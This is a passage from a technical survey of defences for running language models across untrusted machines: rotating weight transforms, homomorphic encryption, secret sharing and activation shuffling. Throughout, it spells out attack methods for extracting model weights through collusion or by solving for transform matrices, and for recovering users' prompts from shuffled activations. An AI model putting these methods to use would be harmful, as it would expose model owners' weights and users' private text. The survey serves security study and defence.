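The approximation on the right is accurate only when pRT is small. With p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 8, pRT reaches 1 after 100 steps, so the approximation gives a probability of 1, while the exact formula gives 2.6%. The exact probability rises to about 50% after 250 steps and 99% after 670. If a step lasts 30 seconds, an attacker who owns only one machine in a thousand has an even chance of collecting the model in about two hours.

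### Making old shards useless

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to keep changing the shards so that those collected at different times don't fit together. Long and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

As a simple example with single numbers, suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 3 and the next begins by multiplying by 5, which gives 15 in total. The two machines choose a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides its weight by 2, so the weights become 6 and 2.5. Later they repeat the step with 4, and the weights become 24 and 0.625. The product is always 15. But an attacker who copied the 6 from the first machine and later copied the 0.625 from the second gets 3.75, because the factor of 4 is missing.

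In a real model, the weights are matrices. Let V be the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. The first machine generates a random invertible matrix M, and since MM⁻¹ changes nothing,

VU = (VM)(M⁻¹U).

The first machine replaces V with VM, and its neighbour replaces U with M⁻¹U. After t rounds with matrices M₁ to M_t, the stored weights are

V_t = V M₁M₂…M_t and U_t = (M₁M₂…M_t)⁻¹U.

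An attacker who has V from step t and U from a later step s can make them fit only by inserting the product of all the matrices in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix:

B = M_{t+1}…M_s, so that V_t B U_s = VU.

For Llama 3.2 1B, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, B has about 4.2 million entries. Both machines have access to each new M and are supposed to delete it after use. An attacker at either stage therefore knows the latest M and can combine shards that are one step apart. To prevent this, newcomers must wait two steps before they receive a stage.

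Long and colleagues mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Rounding errors then grow in proportion to the number of rounds instead of exponentially.

### Normalisation and skip connections

This change would disrupt some steps in a language model, including normalisation, which keeps the numbers in an activation from becoming too large or small. A common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared numbers. If M doubled every number in the vector, normalisation would remove the doubling, and the M⁻¹ in the next weight matrix would then halve a vector that was already correct.

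To avoid this, the stage stores an extra matrix N that starts out random and orthogonal. Every round replaces N with M⁻¹N. When the disguised vector xM arrives, the machine calculates the root mean square of

xM · M⁻¹N = xN,

which is the same as that of x because N preserves length. It divides xM by this number, and the M⁻¹ in the next weight matrix removes the M as intended. If N started as the identity matrix, it would record the inverse of all the transforms so far, and the random start hides them. RMSNorm also multiplies each position by a learned factor, and the machine moves these factors into the next weight matrix. When M is itself orthogonal, it doesn't change the vector's length and the layer would work without N. The extra matrix matters for the other kind of transform that Long and colleagues tested, which stretches some directions slightly.

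Skip connections need another correction. Let A be the product of all transforms so far at a stage's entrance and C the product at its exit. The stage's weights turn an input xA into a result multiplied by C, but the copy of the input on the skip path is still multiplied by A, so the machine can't add the two. It therefore multiplies the copy by a stored matrix A⁻¹C:

xA · A⁻¹C = xC.

This matrix makes theft harder because it depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage. Without skip connections, an attacker could combine a stage's entrance weights from one time with its exit weights from another, so she would only have to capture each pair of neighbouring stages at about the same time. Long and colleagues argue that with skip connections, she has to capture all the stages at about the same time.

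### How the odds depend on the attacker's size

By "about the same time", Long and colleagues mean within three consecutive steps, because the attacker can use the latest matrices to convert shards from the first and third steps to the second. Her chance of holding a given stage during three steps is about 3pR. There are T − 2 such windows in T steps, so her chance of success is approximately

(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

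With the same values as before, 3pR is 0.03. After a million steps, or almost a year at 30 seconds per step, the chance is about 7 in 10 million.

The result is very sensitive to p because the formula raises p to the eighth power. The table uses the same R and S but applies the exact formula instead of the approximation.

| Attacker's share of machines | Chance in any three steps | Steps until the attacker has an even chance | Time at 30 seconds per step |
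|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 in 10 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 million years |
| 0.5% | 1.4 in 10 million | 4.8 million | 4.6 years |
| 1% | 2 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 11 days |
| 2% | 1.8 in 1,000 | 380 | 3 hours |

Long and colleagues say that the risk is small even over very long periods if 3pR is below about 0.2. That is true for models with many stages, but with eight stages and 3pR = 0.2, the attacker has about a 70% chance of success within a million steps. Dividing the model into 16 stages raises the time an attacker with 1% of the machines would need for an even chance from 11 days to about 1,500 years. Extra copies of each stage protect the network against dropouts but make extraction easier, because the attacker's machines have more positions they could fill. With 100 copies instead of 10, an attacker with only 0.1% of the machines would need about 12 days for an even chance.

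The waiting period makes extraction harder for an attacker with few machines than the table suggests. The formula allows one machine to count for several stages in the same window, but a machine that has to wait two steps before rejoining can supply only one stage. To collect eight stages within three steps, the attacker needs at least eight machines, each assigned to a different stage.

### Tests on small models

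The transforms barely affect a model's answers if they are applied to high-precision weights. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, equivalent to three and a half days of operation at one transform every 30 seconds. Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 when the machine stored each weight with 32 bits. With 16-bit weights, errors accumulated until the models became unusable. To avoid this, the machine can keep a high-precision copy on disk, apply each transform to that copy and reload the 16-bit weights from it.

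Running Llama 3.2 1B with a transform every 30 seconds took about 3% longer and used 0.1% more network traffic and 10% more graphics memory. Most of the added memory holds the extra matrices on the skip paths and in the normalisation steps. All experiments were simulations on a single machine, so these figures don't account for the difficulties of coordinating transforms between computers in different countries.

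Training also worked, and took 1.6% longer. Three sizes of GPT-2 reached almost the same final error with orthogonal transforms as without any. Transforms that stretched vectors did as well only when they stretched them very slightly. But training requires a suitable optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The widely used Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to apply a transform. Long and colleagues used a newer optimiser, Muon, which avoids this problem.

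They also tried to repair a stolen model. They took Llama 3.2 1B, treated every layer as a separate stage and combined layers from different steps. The result had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. They then trained it on web text. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and reaching 17 took at least 80%.

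The 60% result falls short of Long's original requirement that a thief would have to spend more than the cost of training from scratch. Long and colleagues instead regard anything above a tenth of that cost as probably out of reach for individual attackers. Their test also made the thief's task harder in two ways. It mismatched every boundary between layers, whereas a model split into eight stages has only seven boundaries between stages. And the attack they describe fine-tunes the stitched weights instead of keeping them fixed and searching only for the missing bridge matrices. For seven boundaries in a model of this width, those matrices have 29 million entries in total, compared with a billion weights. Whether this narrower search would be cheaper is an open question.

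### Possible ways around the defence

No independent attack on Unextractable Protocol Models appears to have been published by October 2026. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but the table shows that an honest majority isn't enough to protect a model with eight stages. If the owners of 2% of the machines colluded, they could expect to assemble the model within hours. Once they held all eight stages at the same moment, they wouldn't have to defeat the transforms, because their shards would already fit together.

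The calculations also assume that an attacker knows only the most recent matrices, but she could keep the earlier ones too. If her machine stays at stage 2 all day, it can save every matrix it receives, and she can multiply them to get the bridge matrices at both ends of that stage. Another of her machines could then copy stage 1 in the morning and stage 3 in the evening, and all three shards would fit together. For a model with eight stages, she could leave four machines at stages 2, 4, 6 and 8 and move a fifth through the remaining stages in turn. The two-step wait wouldn't stop her. Long and colleagues suggest that machines should keep the stage they are first assigned, which would make it harder for the fifth machine to change stages but easier for the other four to collect long records of matrices.

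An attacker might not even have to stay. Once training has finished, only the transforms change a stage's weights. If she copies the same stage at steps t and s, she has V_t and

V_s = V_t B.

This has the same form as the equation for a linear layer, with the rows of V_t as inputs, the rows of V_s as outputs and B as the unknown matrix. The last matrix in a Llama layer has more rows than columns, so it should usually provide enough equations. Even with the skip connections, the attacker would then only have to catch each pair of neighbouring stages at about the same time. By Long and colleagues' formula for this easier case, an attacker with 0.1% of the machines would have an even chance of success in about 2,700 steps, or less than a day. During training the weights also change for other reasons, so the shards would fit together less well.

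Long and colleagues consider an attack that uses activations. For the same input, let X be the activations leaving a stage at one step, and X′ the activations at the same boundary at a later step. Then X′ = XB, and an attacker with enough independent rows can solve for B. They consider this impractical because the network sends varied data to randomly chosen machines, so the same input is very unlikely to reach the attacker twice. They also discuss an attacker who controls an earlier stage and sends the same false activations both times. Other participants could detect her by comparing her outputs with those of machines that hold copies of the same stage.

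But the network sells answers, so the attacker could also be a customer. She could submit the same long texts at both times and record the activations when they passed through her machines. With ten copies of each stage, a request would reach a given copy about one time in ten, so she might have to repeat each text several times. For Llama 3.2 1B, she would need at least 2,048 tokens with linearly independent activations. If this worked, she could combine shards from any two times, and her odds would be roughly the same as without the defence. The network could refuse repeated prompts, but it would have to compare its customers' prompts to detect them.

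These weaknesses follow from the equations, and nobody appears to have tested them on a running network. A test should be fairly easy, since Long and colleagues ran their experiments on one machine with public models.

The scheme doesn't protect prompts, because the owners of first-stage machines can still read them directly. At later stages, the scheme would make Fan and Wang's attack harder, because that attack requires the weights of all the earlier layers. But an attacker could still submit her own texts and train a classifier on the resulting activations, as Luo and colleagues did. The transforms would hardly hinder her, because her machine receives every new matrix at its own boundaries, and she can use these matrices to convert later activations back to the form she trained the classifier on.

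## Computing on encrypted or divided data

A machine that computes on ordinary numbers can also store them for its owner to study. Cryptographers have found two ways for machines to compute on numbers they can't interpret. In secure multi-party computation, several machines each hold a random-looking part of every number and compute the result together. In homomorphic encryption, one machine computes on encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result. Researchers have applied both methods to language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but generating each token takes hundreds or thousands of times longer than it does on unprotected data.

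### Dividing a number between two machines

Suppose a user wants two machines to compute with the number 13 without learning it. She picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 60, and sends it to machine 1. She sends 50 to machine 2. The two shares add up to 110, which is 13 in arithmetic modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96. Machine 1 has only a random number. Machine 2 can't learn anything about the secret from its 50, however much computing power it has, because each possible secret matches exactly one value of the other share, and all those values are equally likely.

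Addition requires no communication. If the user also divides 5 into 70 and 32, each machine adds its own two shares. The results are 33 and 82, which together make 18.

Multiplication is harder, because the product of 60 + 50 and 70 + 32 includes terms such as 60 × 32, whose factors are on different machines. In 1991 the cryptographer Donald Beaver proposed preparing random triples in advance. A triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all divided between the machines in the same way:

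| Number | Value | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 13 | 60 | 50 |
| y | 5 | 70 | 32 |
| a | 4 | 30 | 71 |
| b | 9 | 88 | 18 |
| c = ab | 36 | 90 | 43 |

The machines subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, exchange the results and learn that x − a = 9. In the same way they learn that y − b = −4. Because a and b are random and unknown to both machines, these differences reveal nothing about x and y. The product is

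xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 36 + 81 − 16 − 36 = 65.

Each machine computes its share of the first three terms, and machine 1 adds the last. They end up with 47 and 18, which add up to 65. They must then discard the triple, because using it again would reveal the difference between two secrets.

The same method works with whole matrices, so a linear layer needs only one exchange of messages. The owner of the model can divide the weights as well as the text, so that neither machine can read the weights or the text. None of the defences described earlier protects both from the machines that do the computing.

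Unlike a shard, a share of the weights has as many entries as the full model, and programs commonly use 64 bits for each entry instead of 16. Dividing BLOOM into shares between two machines would therefore take 1.4 terabytes on each, four times the size of the ordinary model. A network could still divide the layers as Petals does, with a pair of machines for each block.

### Multiplying an encrypted vector by a matrix

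Most recent homomorphic systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, define its encryption in a form that small numbers can illustrate. To encrypt a number m, the user picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = −as + Δm + e (mod Q),

where s is her secret key, Δ is a scaling factor and Q is the modulus. The pair (a, b) is the ciphertext. To decrypt it, she computes as + b, which gives Δm + e, and divides by Δ.

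In an example with s = 7, Δ = 100 and Q = 10,000, the user wants to multiply the vector (2, 1) by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2). The correct result is (10, 4). With a = 1234 and e = 1, the encryption of 2 is (1234, 1563). With a = 4321 and e = −2, the encryption of 1 is (4321, 9851).

For the first result, the server multiplies both numbers in the first ciphertext by 3 and both in the second by 4, then adds the corresponding numbers. Modulo 10,000, this gives (986, 4093). The user computes 986 × 7 + 4093, which is 995 modulo 10,000, and divides by 100 to get 9.95. The second result is 3.97. The server never had the key or the numbers 2 and 1.

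The errors of 1 and −2 have grown to −5 and −3 because the server multiplied them along with the data. The scheme needs these errors because without them, anyone who knew a few encrypted numbers could solve for the key. In a real system, a and s are polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. This makes guessing the key infeasible and lets one ciphertext hold 32,768 numbers that the server processes at once.

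Real weights are fractions, so the server scales them by Δ too. The product then contains Δ twice, and dividing by Δ to correct this shrinks the modulus by the same factor. Each multiplication therefore uses up part of the modulus. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that allow 13 multiplications in a row. The server then has to restore the modulus through bootstrapping, a long encrypted calculation. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of about 19 milliseconds for one bootstrapping operation on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, but a model needs a great many of these operations.

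### Where the time goes in one layer

A layer of Llama normalises its input and multiplies it by three weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values. It multiplies each query by the stored keys, turns the results into proportions with the softmax function, and uses these to average the values. The layer then applies another weight matrix, normalises again, and applies two wide matrices, the SiLU activation function and a final matrix.

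Homomorphic encryption can handle matrix multiplication directly but not softmax, normalisation or SiLU, which require exponentials, divisions and square roots. The server has to replace these functions with polynomials, which use only additions and multiplications. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound under which the polynomial degree required grows in proportion to the range of inputs. A few extreme activations can therefore slow down the whole calculation. Park and colleagues reduced these extremes by putting fixed tokens before the prompt and rotating the activations, which spreads a large number over many positions.

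Each polynomial is accurate only within a chosen range. Fan and colleagues set the ranges using sample text and added a safety margin, but they note that some prompts may still fall outside. Within the ranges, the loss of quality is small. When they ran the polynomials without encryption, Llama's perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79.

With secret sharing, the machines can compute these functions more directly, but they have to exchange many messages. For softmax, they first find the largest input and subtract it from every input. Each resulting number x is zero or negative, and the machines write it as −z ln 2 + p, where z is a whole number and p lies between −ln 2 and 0. A short polynomial approximates e^p, and halving the result z times gives e^x. For x = −2, z is 2 and p is −0.614, so e^p is 0.541 and two halvings give 0.135.

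Finding the maximum, computing z and dividing by the total all require further exchanges. If each layer needed 50 exchanges, a 32-layer model on machines with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds would have 160 seconds of network delay per token. PermLLM and Centaur avoid much of this delay by computing these steps on shuffled activations.

*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods in a system called CryptoGen. The server uses homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplications. Before a non-linear step, it subtracts a random number from the encrypted activation and sends the result to the user's machine, which decrypts it. If the activation is 13 and the random number is 60, the user's machine gets −47, which is 50 modulo 97. The server and the user's machine now hold the same shares as in the example above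 and can continue with secret sharing. Afterwards, the user's machine encrypts its share of the result, and the server adds its own. The user's machine also helps refresh noisy ciphertexts, so the system needs no bootstrapping, but the machine must stay connected throughout.

Linear layers can take much of the running time in homomorphic systems, although designers often assume they take little. Fan and colleagues measured 11.1 seconds for one layer of Llama-3-8B with a 128-token prompt. The weight matrices and SiLU together took 5.65 seconds, bootstrapping took 2.3, and attention, including softmax, took 1.4. Yu and colleagues measured 3 seconds per layer for each new token, of which bootstrapping took 1.8 and softmax only 0.02. Non-linear functions add time mostly indirectly, because their polynomials use up the modulus that bootstrapping restores.

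Matrix multiplication also takes most of the time in CryptoGen. One layer of GPT-2 took 65.6 seconds with 512 tokens of text. Multiplying encrypted queries, keys and values took 56.7 seconds of that, and the non-linear steps took 2.3 seconds.

### Who computes and what stays hidden

The main designs differ in who has to take part and in who can read the weights.

| Design | Machines involved | Who can't read the text | Who can't read the weights |
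|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | One server | The server | The user |
| Encryption combined with shares | The server and the user's machine | The server | The user |
| Shares on two servers, with keys prepared in advance | Two servers and a dealer | Either server alone | Either server alone, if the owner divides the weights |
| Shares on three servers | Three servers | Any one server | Any one server, if the owner divides the weights |

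Most of these systems assume honest-but-curious parties. In the first two designs, the server has the weights in readable form. That suits a company serving its own model, but in a network like Petals, each machine's owner could still copy its shard. Encryption would hide the activations, but the machines wouldn't need a fast connection to pass them on. With Yu and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext at its smallest modulus is about 0.9 megabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry in less than a tenth of a second.

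Dividing the work within a layer is much harder. A study by You and colleagues found that splitting a single bootstrapping operation between RTX 4090 graphics cards in the same computer did not make it faster, because moving the data took more time than dividing the computation saved. The links between those cards were more than a thousand times faster than a 100 megabit-per-second connection.

### From Iron to the latest results

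Iron, published in 2022, adapted two-party protocols to the main parts of a language model, including softmax and normalisation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts Iron's traffic at about 285 gigabytes and that of BOLT, a later system, at about 60 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, sending that much data would take more than six hours for Iron and about 80 minutes for BOLT.

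PUMA was the first such system to run a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). It used three parties and took about five minutes per token. BumbleBee ran LLaMA-7B with only two parties, so it didn't need a third machine that both sides trusted not to collude. It took about eight minutes per token on ordinary processors. Most evaluations in this line of work use models no larger than BERT, which has at most a few hundred million parameters.

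*FuseFSS* (2026) describes a faster method for two servers, based on function secret sharing. A dealer gives each server a key for every non-linear function in advance. The servers exchange the input with a random mask added, and each applies its key to the masked number to get a share of the function's result. This saves many rounds of messages, but each key works only once. One run of BERT-large on 128 tokens took 3 seconds and used 37 gigabytes of keys. The servers also exchanged 2.4 gigabytes, so they would need a link of more than 6 gigabits per second to finish in that time.

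Homomorphic systems have improved quickly, partly through better programming. THOR's developers reported that it took 602 seconds to run BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, on an A100 processor. You et al. ran the same encrypted algorithm on the same type of processor in 24.6 seconds. For Llama-3-8B with 128 tokens, Park et al. cite 295 seconds on eight H100s for *Cerium* (2025), a system that spreads encrypted calculations over several processors. You et al. took 25.3 seconds on the same number of H100s, using a different encrypted algorithm.

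In the table, a dash marks a stage that the researchers did not time separately.

| Source | Model | Prompt tokens | Time for the prompt | Time per new token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FuseFSS* | BERT-large | 128 | 3 s | – | Two servers with one graphics card each |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 366 s | – | One H100 |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 94.5 s | – | One H100 |
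| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 21.6 s | – | Eight RTX PRO 6000 cards |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 4,096, the last 128 encrypted | 85 s | 33 s | Eight RTX 4090 cards |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 64 | – | 97 s | One A100 |

Only the system in the first row exchanges data between servers while it runs. The others receive an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted result, so a slow network hardly affects them.

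Both times per new token are estimates. Park and colleagues timed one layer and multiplied by 32, while Yu and colleagues timed parts separately and added up the results. Park and colleagues also leave most of the prompt unencrypted, so their method helps only if the user can put everything confidential at the end.

*SecureInfer* (2025) reports 8.44 tokens per second for a system that takes 2.06 times as long as an unprotected graphics card, so the card alone would produce about 17 tokens per second. Park and colleagues' system is about 600 times slower than this rough estimate, Yu and colleagues' about 1,700 times and PUMA about 5,000 times.

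Encrypted inference also needs far more memory. Yu and colleagues report 17 gigabytes for the encrypted keys and values of 1,024 tokens. They report hundreds of gigabytes for the weights, which the server must convert into a form it can multiply with ciphertexts. Fan and colleagues kept total memory use on the processor under 59 gigabytes by converting weights as needed and reusing them.

At these speeds, encryption makes little sense for a public model if the user has a graphics card. Offloading would be faster even for BLOOM, which is more than 20 times as large as these Llama models. Encryption is more useful when the weights are private, but then the owner can't safely put them on strangers' machines in readable form. Only the designs that divide the weights into shares would suit running a private model on a network of strangers' machines, and they require the most communication.

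### Training

Combining updates from several hospitals requires only addition, so secure aggregation takes little computation. Training requires the same multiplications and non-linear functions as inference, plus a backward pass to compute the gradients. The backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If that ratio held under encryption, a single training pass through a million tokens would take about a week at You and colleagues' speed on eight H100s. The server would also have to convert the weights again after every step, because they change.

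*Concrete ML v1.8*, a software package from the homomorphic encryption company Zama, splits fine-tuning between a server and the user's machine. The server computes the model's linear layers on encrypted data, and the user's machine runs gradient descent on an adapter, a small set of added low-rank parameters. The training text and the adapter therefore stay with the user. But the user's machine can decrypt the output of each linear layer, and with enough inputs and outputs it could solve for that layer's weights. This doesn't matter for a public model such as Llama, but the method wouldn't keep a private base model secret from a determined user.

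### When parties collude or cheat

If the owners of two servers add up their shares, they can read everything. In common three-party protocols, each machine holds two of three shares, so any two machines together hold all three. With function secret sharing, the dealer knows the random masks and can expose the data by colluding with one server. Combining homomorphic encryption with shares on the user's machine avoids the collusion problem, because the user has no reason to help the server read her own prompt. With homomorphic encryption alone, any number of servers can collude without learning the text, as long as the user keeps her key secret.

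An open network can't easily ensure that its servers have different owners. Suppose it picks three machines at random for each prompt, and an attacker owns a share p of a large pool. The chance that she gets at least two of them is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

An attacker who controlled 1% of the machines could read roughly one prompt in 3,400. If a user sent 1,000 prompts, there would be a 26% chance that she could read at least one. If the network divided private weights among randomly chosen machines, she could extract each layer the same way, and she would get another chance each time the network reassigned the weights.

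A malicious machine can also falsify a result. In the multiplication above, machine 2 should send 76 as its share of x − a. If it sends 77, the machines compute 70 instead of 65, and the basic protocol doesn't detect the error. Stronger protocols attach a check value to every number, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that no machine knows in full. A machine that changes its share can't make the matching change to the check value, except by a lucky guess. These checks add computation and communication. Park and colleagues cite Mosformer (2025), a three-party system designed to withstand malicious participants.

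Cheating can also expose weights. In CryptoGen, a user could encrypt a false share after a non-linear step to shift the next layer's input by any amount she chose. Zhang and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol. In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl and colleagues used similar tampering to extract weights from earlier protocols for neural networks, with far fewer queries than an ordinary user would need.

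A server that uses homomorphic encryption can run a smaller model than it promised or return a meaningless answer, and encryption alone doesn't let the user detect this. The user can also accidentally reveal her key by sharing a decrypted result. In the example above, the server has the ciphertext (986, 4093). If the user told it the exact decrypted value, 995, the server could solve 986s + 4093 = 995 modulo 10,000, which leaves only two possible keys, 7 and 5,007. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that this kind of attack works on real implementations of CKKS. Users can avoid it by keeping decrypted values private or adding fresh noise before sharing them.

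### What the answers still reveal

Even a perfect protocol gives the user the same answers as the unprotected model, so it doesn't protect whatever she can learn from them. *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompting method that made GPT-3.5-turbo print some of its training data. Encryption wouldn't stop this kind of attack or prevent someone from training an imitation model on the answers.

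Homomorphic encryption can even reveal more about a model's parameters than an ordinary service does. After each pass through the model, the next token has to be chosen from the encrypted scores. Choosing under encryption requires many comparisons, and Park and colleagues left this step out of their system. It is simpler to send all the scores to the user, who decrypts them and chooses the token. But with enough complete lists of scores, a user could carry out Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer. For Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the attack would need slightly more than 4,096 lists. At Yu and colleagues' speed, collecting them would take about four and a half days. The company could limit the number of requests, but it couldn't read the prompts to look for signs of an attack.

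## Disguising activations and parameters

Cryptographic protection makes a language model hundreds or thousands of times slower. A faster approach is to disguise the activations. The user shuffles the numbers in each vector, or rotates the vector with a secret matrix, and the model's owner alters the weights to match. An untrusted machine can then run the model on the disguised numbers at close to normal speed. Researchers have broken several of these disguises, mostly without finding the secret shuffle.

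### Why the answer survives

Suppose a server has to multiply x = (5, −1, 2) by a matrix W with rows (1, 2), (0, 3) and (4, 1). The correct result is

5(1, 2) − 1(0, 3) + 2(4, 1) = (13, 9).

The user sends (2, 5, −1) instead, and the server holds the rows of W in the same new order. The server computes 2(4, 1) + 5(1, 2) − 1(0, 3), which is again (13, 9), because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. If the owner also swapped the two columns of W, the server would get (9, 13), and the user would swap them back.

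In general, let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its transpose Pᵀ undoes the shuffle, so

(xP)(PᵀW) = xW.

The same equation holds if P is a rotation, but rotations don't work with every step of a model. An activation function treats each number separately, so shuffling its inputs only shuffles its outputs. A rotation mixes the numbers, which can change the results. For example, one rotation turns (3, −4) into (4.8, −1.4). A function that replaces negative numbers with zero changes this to (4.8, 0), and rotating back gives (3.84, −2.88) instead of the correct (3, 0).

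Normalisation and skip connections can work with either kind of disguise, as they do in Unextractable Protocol Models. In attention, the disguise cancels out when the server multiplies a query q by a key k, since (qP)(kP)ᵀ = qkᵀ. The server therefore computes the correct attention scores, but also sees them undisguised.

### STIP, Centaur and PermLLM

In STIP, a scheme by Yuan and colleagues, a developer shuffles a private model's weights and gives them to a server. The user receives the embedding table and two permutations, one for her input and one for the output. She shuffles her prompt's embeddings, and the server runs the model as usual. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the speed and accuracy of this approach as comparable to those of an unprotected model.

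All users of the same shuffled copy need the same input permutation, because it has to match the weights. A server owner who signed up as a user would receive the permutation and could unshuffle everyone's prompts. With the embedding table, she would also have a working copy of the model. STIP needs the server and the users to be separate parties, which an open network can't ensure.

Luo, Chen and colleagues also found that the undisguised attention scores reveal the prompt. On GPT-2 Large, the best of three inversion attacks recovered the text from these scores with a ROUGE-L of 96.7 out of 100, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Their system, Centaur, keeps the shuffled weights but divides each activation into two shares, one for the developer's machine and one for the cloud server. Each machine multiplies its share by the shuffled weights without communicating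 with the other. For a non-linear step, the developer's machine sends its share to the cloud server, which adds the two shares to recover the shuffled activation, applies the function and divides the result into new shares.

Centaur gives the same answers as the unprotected model and runs 5 to 30 times faster than earlier systems based on secret sharing. It assumes that the cloud server's owner does not collude with the developer or the user.

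*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets the user's machine compute the non-linear steps. The provider and the user hold shares of each activation, and a third party prepares the random triples for multiplication. Before a non-linear step, the provider's machine chooses a secret order, and the user's machine receives the activation's numbers in that order. For softmax and normalisation, which work on one row at a time, *PermLLM* shuffles the numbers within each row differently and then shuffles the rows.

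PermLLM also shuffles the final scores so that the user can't collect them to calculate the model's last layer. The user's machine picks a position in the shuffled list and uses homomorphic encryption to look up the token at that position. With ChatGLM-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, PermLLM took about 3 seconds per token on a 1-gigabit-per-second connection with a 10-millisecond round-trip time. PUMA took about five minutes per token for a model of similar size.

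The security argument for all three schemes relies on the number of possible orders. Luo, Chen and colleagues calculate that a vector of 1,280 numbers can be arranged in about 2¹¹³⁷² ways. Zheng and colleagues concede that shuffling wouldn't stop an attacker with unlimited computing power, but they consider it safe in practice because an attacker can't try every order.

### Why the number of orders does not settle the matter

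Shuffling an activation leaves its set of values unchanged, so an attacker can sometimes identify the token without knowing the permutation. Suppose she knows that "cat" produces (0.4, −1.1, 0.7) and "dog" produces (0.9, −0.2, −1.3). If she receives (0.7, 0.4, −1.1), she can sort all three vectors from lowest to highest and see that the token was "cat". Using a new permutation for every vector wouldn't prevent this. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has a similar weakness. It has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers for fun, because the substitute for a common letter is equally common.

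In *Hidden No More* (ICML 2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues turned this idea into an attack on whole prompts. Their preprint, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, describes it in detail. The attacker is an honest-but-curious machine owner who has the weights of a decoder-only model. The attack tests candidates for one token at a time, as SipIt does on undisguised activations, but it sorts the numbers in each activation before comparing them.

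Shuffling the order of the tokens doesn't prevent this attack. Only the first token's row of activations depends on a single token, so the attacker compares her candidates for that token with every row until one matches. She then removes that row and looks for the second token among the rest.

Graphics processors round slightly differently from run to run, so Thomas and colleagues accept a match when the total difference falls below a threshold. They use a language model to put likely tokens first, which reduces the candidates they have to test to about 100 per position. A 50-token prompt takes around two minutes.

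The attack was tested on shuffled activations from six layers of two public models, using 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. When both the numbers within each row and the order of the rows were shuffled, it perfectly recovered at least 99.0% of prompts from Gemma-2-2B and at least 97.6% from Llama-3.1-8B. It also succeeded in smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens, but those used unshuffled activations. The attack hasn't been shown to work when numbers can move freely between rows, which PermLLM allows for activation functions.

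### How far the attack reaches

The servers in STIP and Centaur don't have the original weights, but an attacker can run the shuffled model on shuffled embeddings to produce the shuffled activations she wants to compare. She lacks only the embedding table. In many models, the output layer contains the same numbers as this table, so the server already has them. For other models, Thomas and colleagues suggest collecting embeddings from users' requests. Their published recovery rates are for models whose weights and embeddings the attacker knows.

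They also count PermLLM among the schemes they broke, but this overstates the threat to prompts. In PermLLM as Zheng and colleagues describe it, only the user's machine receives shuffled activations, and the user already knows her prompt. The attack would matter if she rented another machine to do this work. Li, Wang and colleagues' method for calculating a model's weights from shuffled activations is a greater danger to PermLLM, since shuffling is supposed to protect the weights from the user.

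Besides counting possible orders, STIP and Centaur rely on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. Multiplying a vector by a random matrix and shuffling the result produces a vector whose expected distance correlation with the original is no higher than that of a single random weighted sum of the original's numbers. Both papers interpret this to mean that the shuffled vector reveals very little.

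Thomas and colleagues reply that a single weighted sum may be enough, because an attacker choosing among 50,000 tokens needs only a number with enough digits to tell them apart and doesn't have to reconstruct the full vector. The theorem also treats each vector separately, whereas their attack uses the way each activation depends on earlier tokens. Finally, they prove that a low distance correlation doesn't make data hard to recover.

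A little noise seems to protect shuffled activations much more than unshuffled ones. When Thomas and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to Gemma's embeddings, the attack's ROUGE-L score on shuffled activations fell from 100 to 7, with no measurable loss in the model's performance. With the same noise but no shuffling, the attack scored 93. When they reduced the weights to 4 bits, the attack still scored at least 71 on shuffled activations. Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might overcome the noise.

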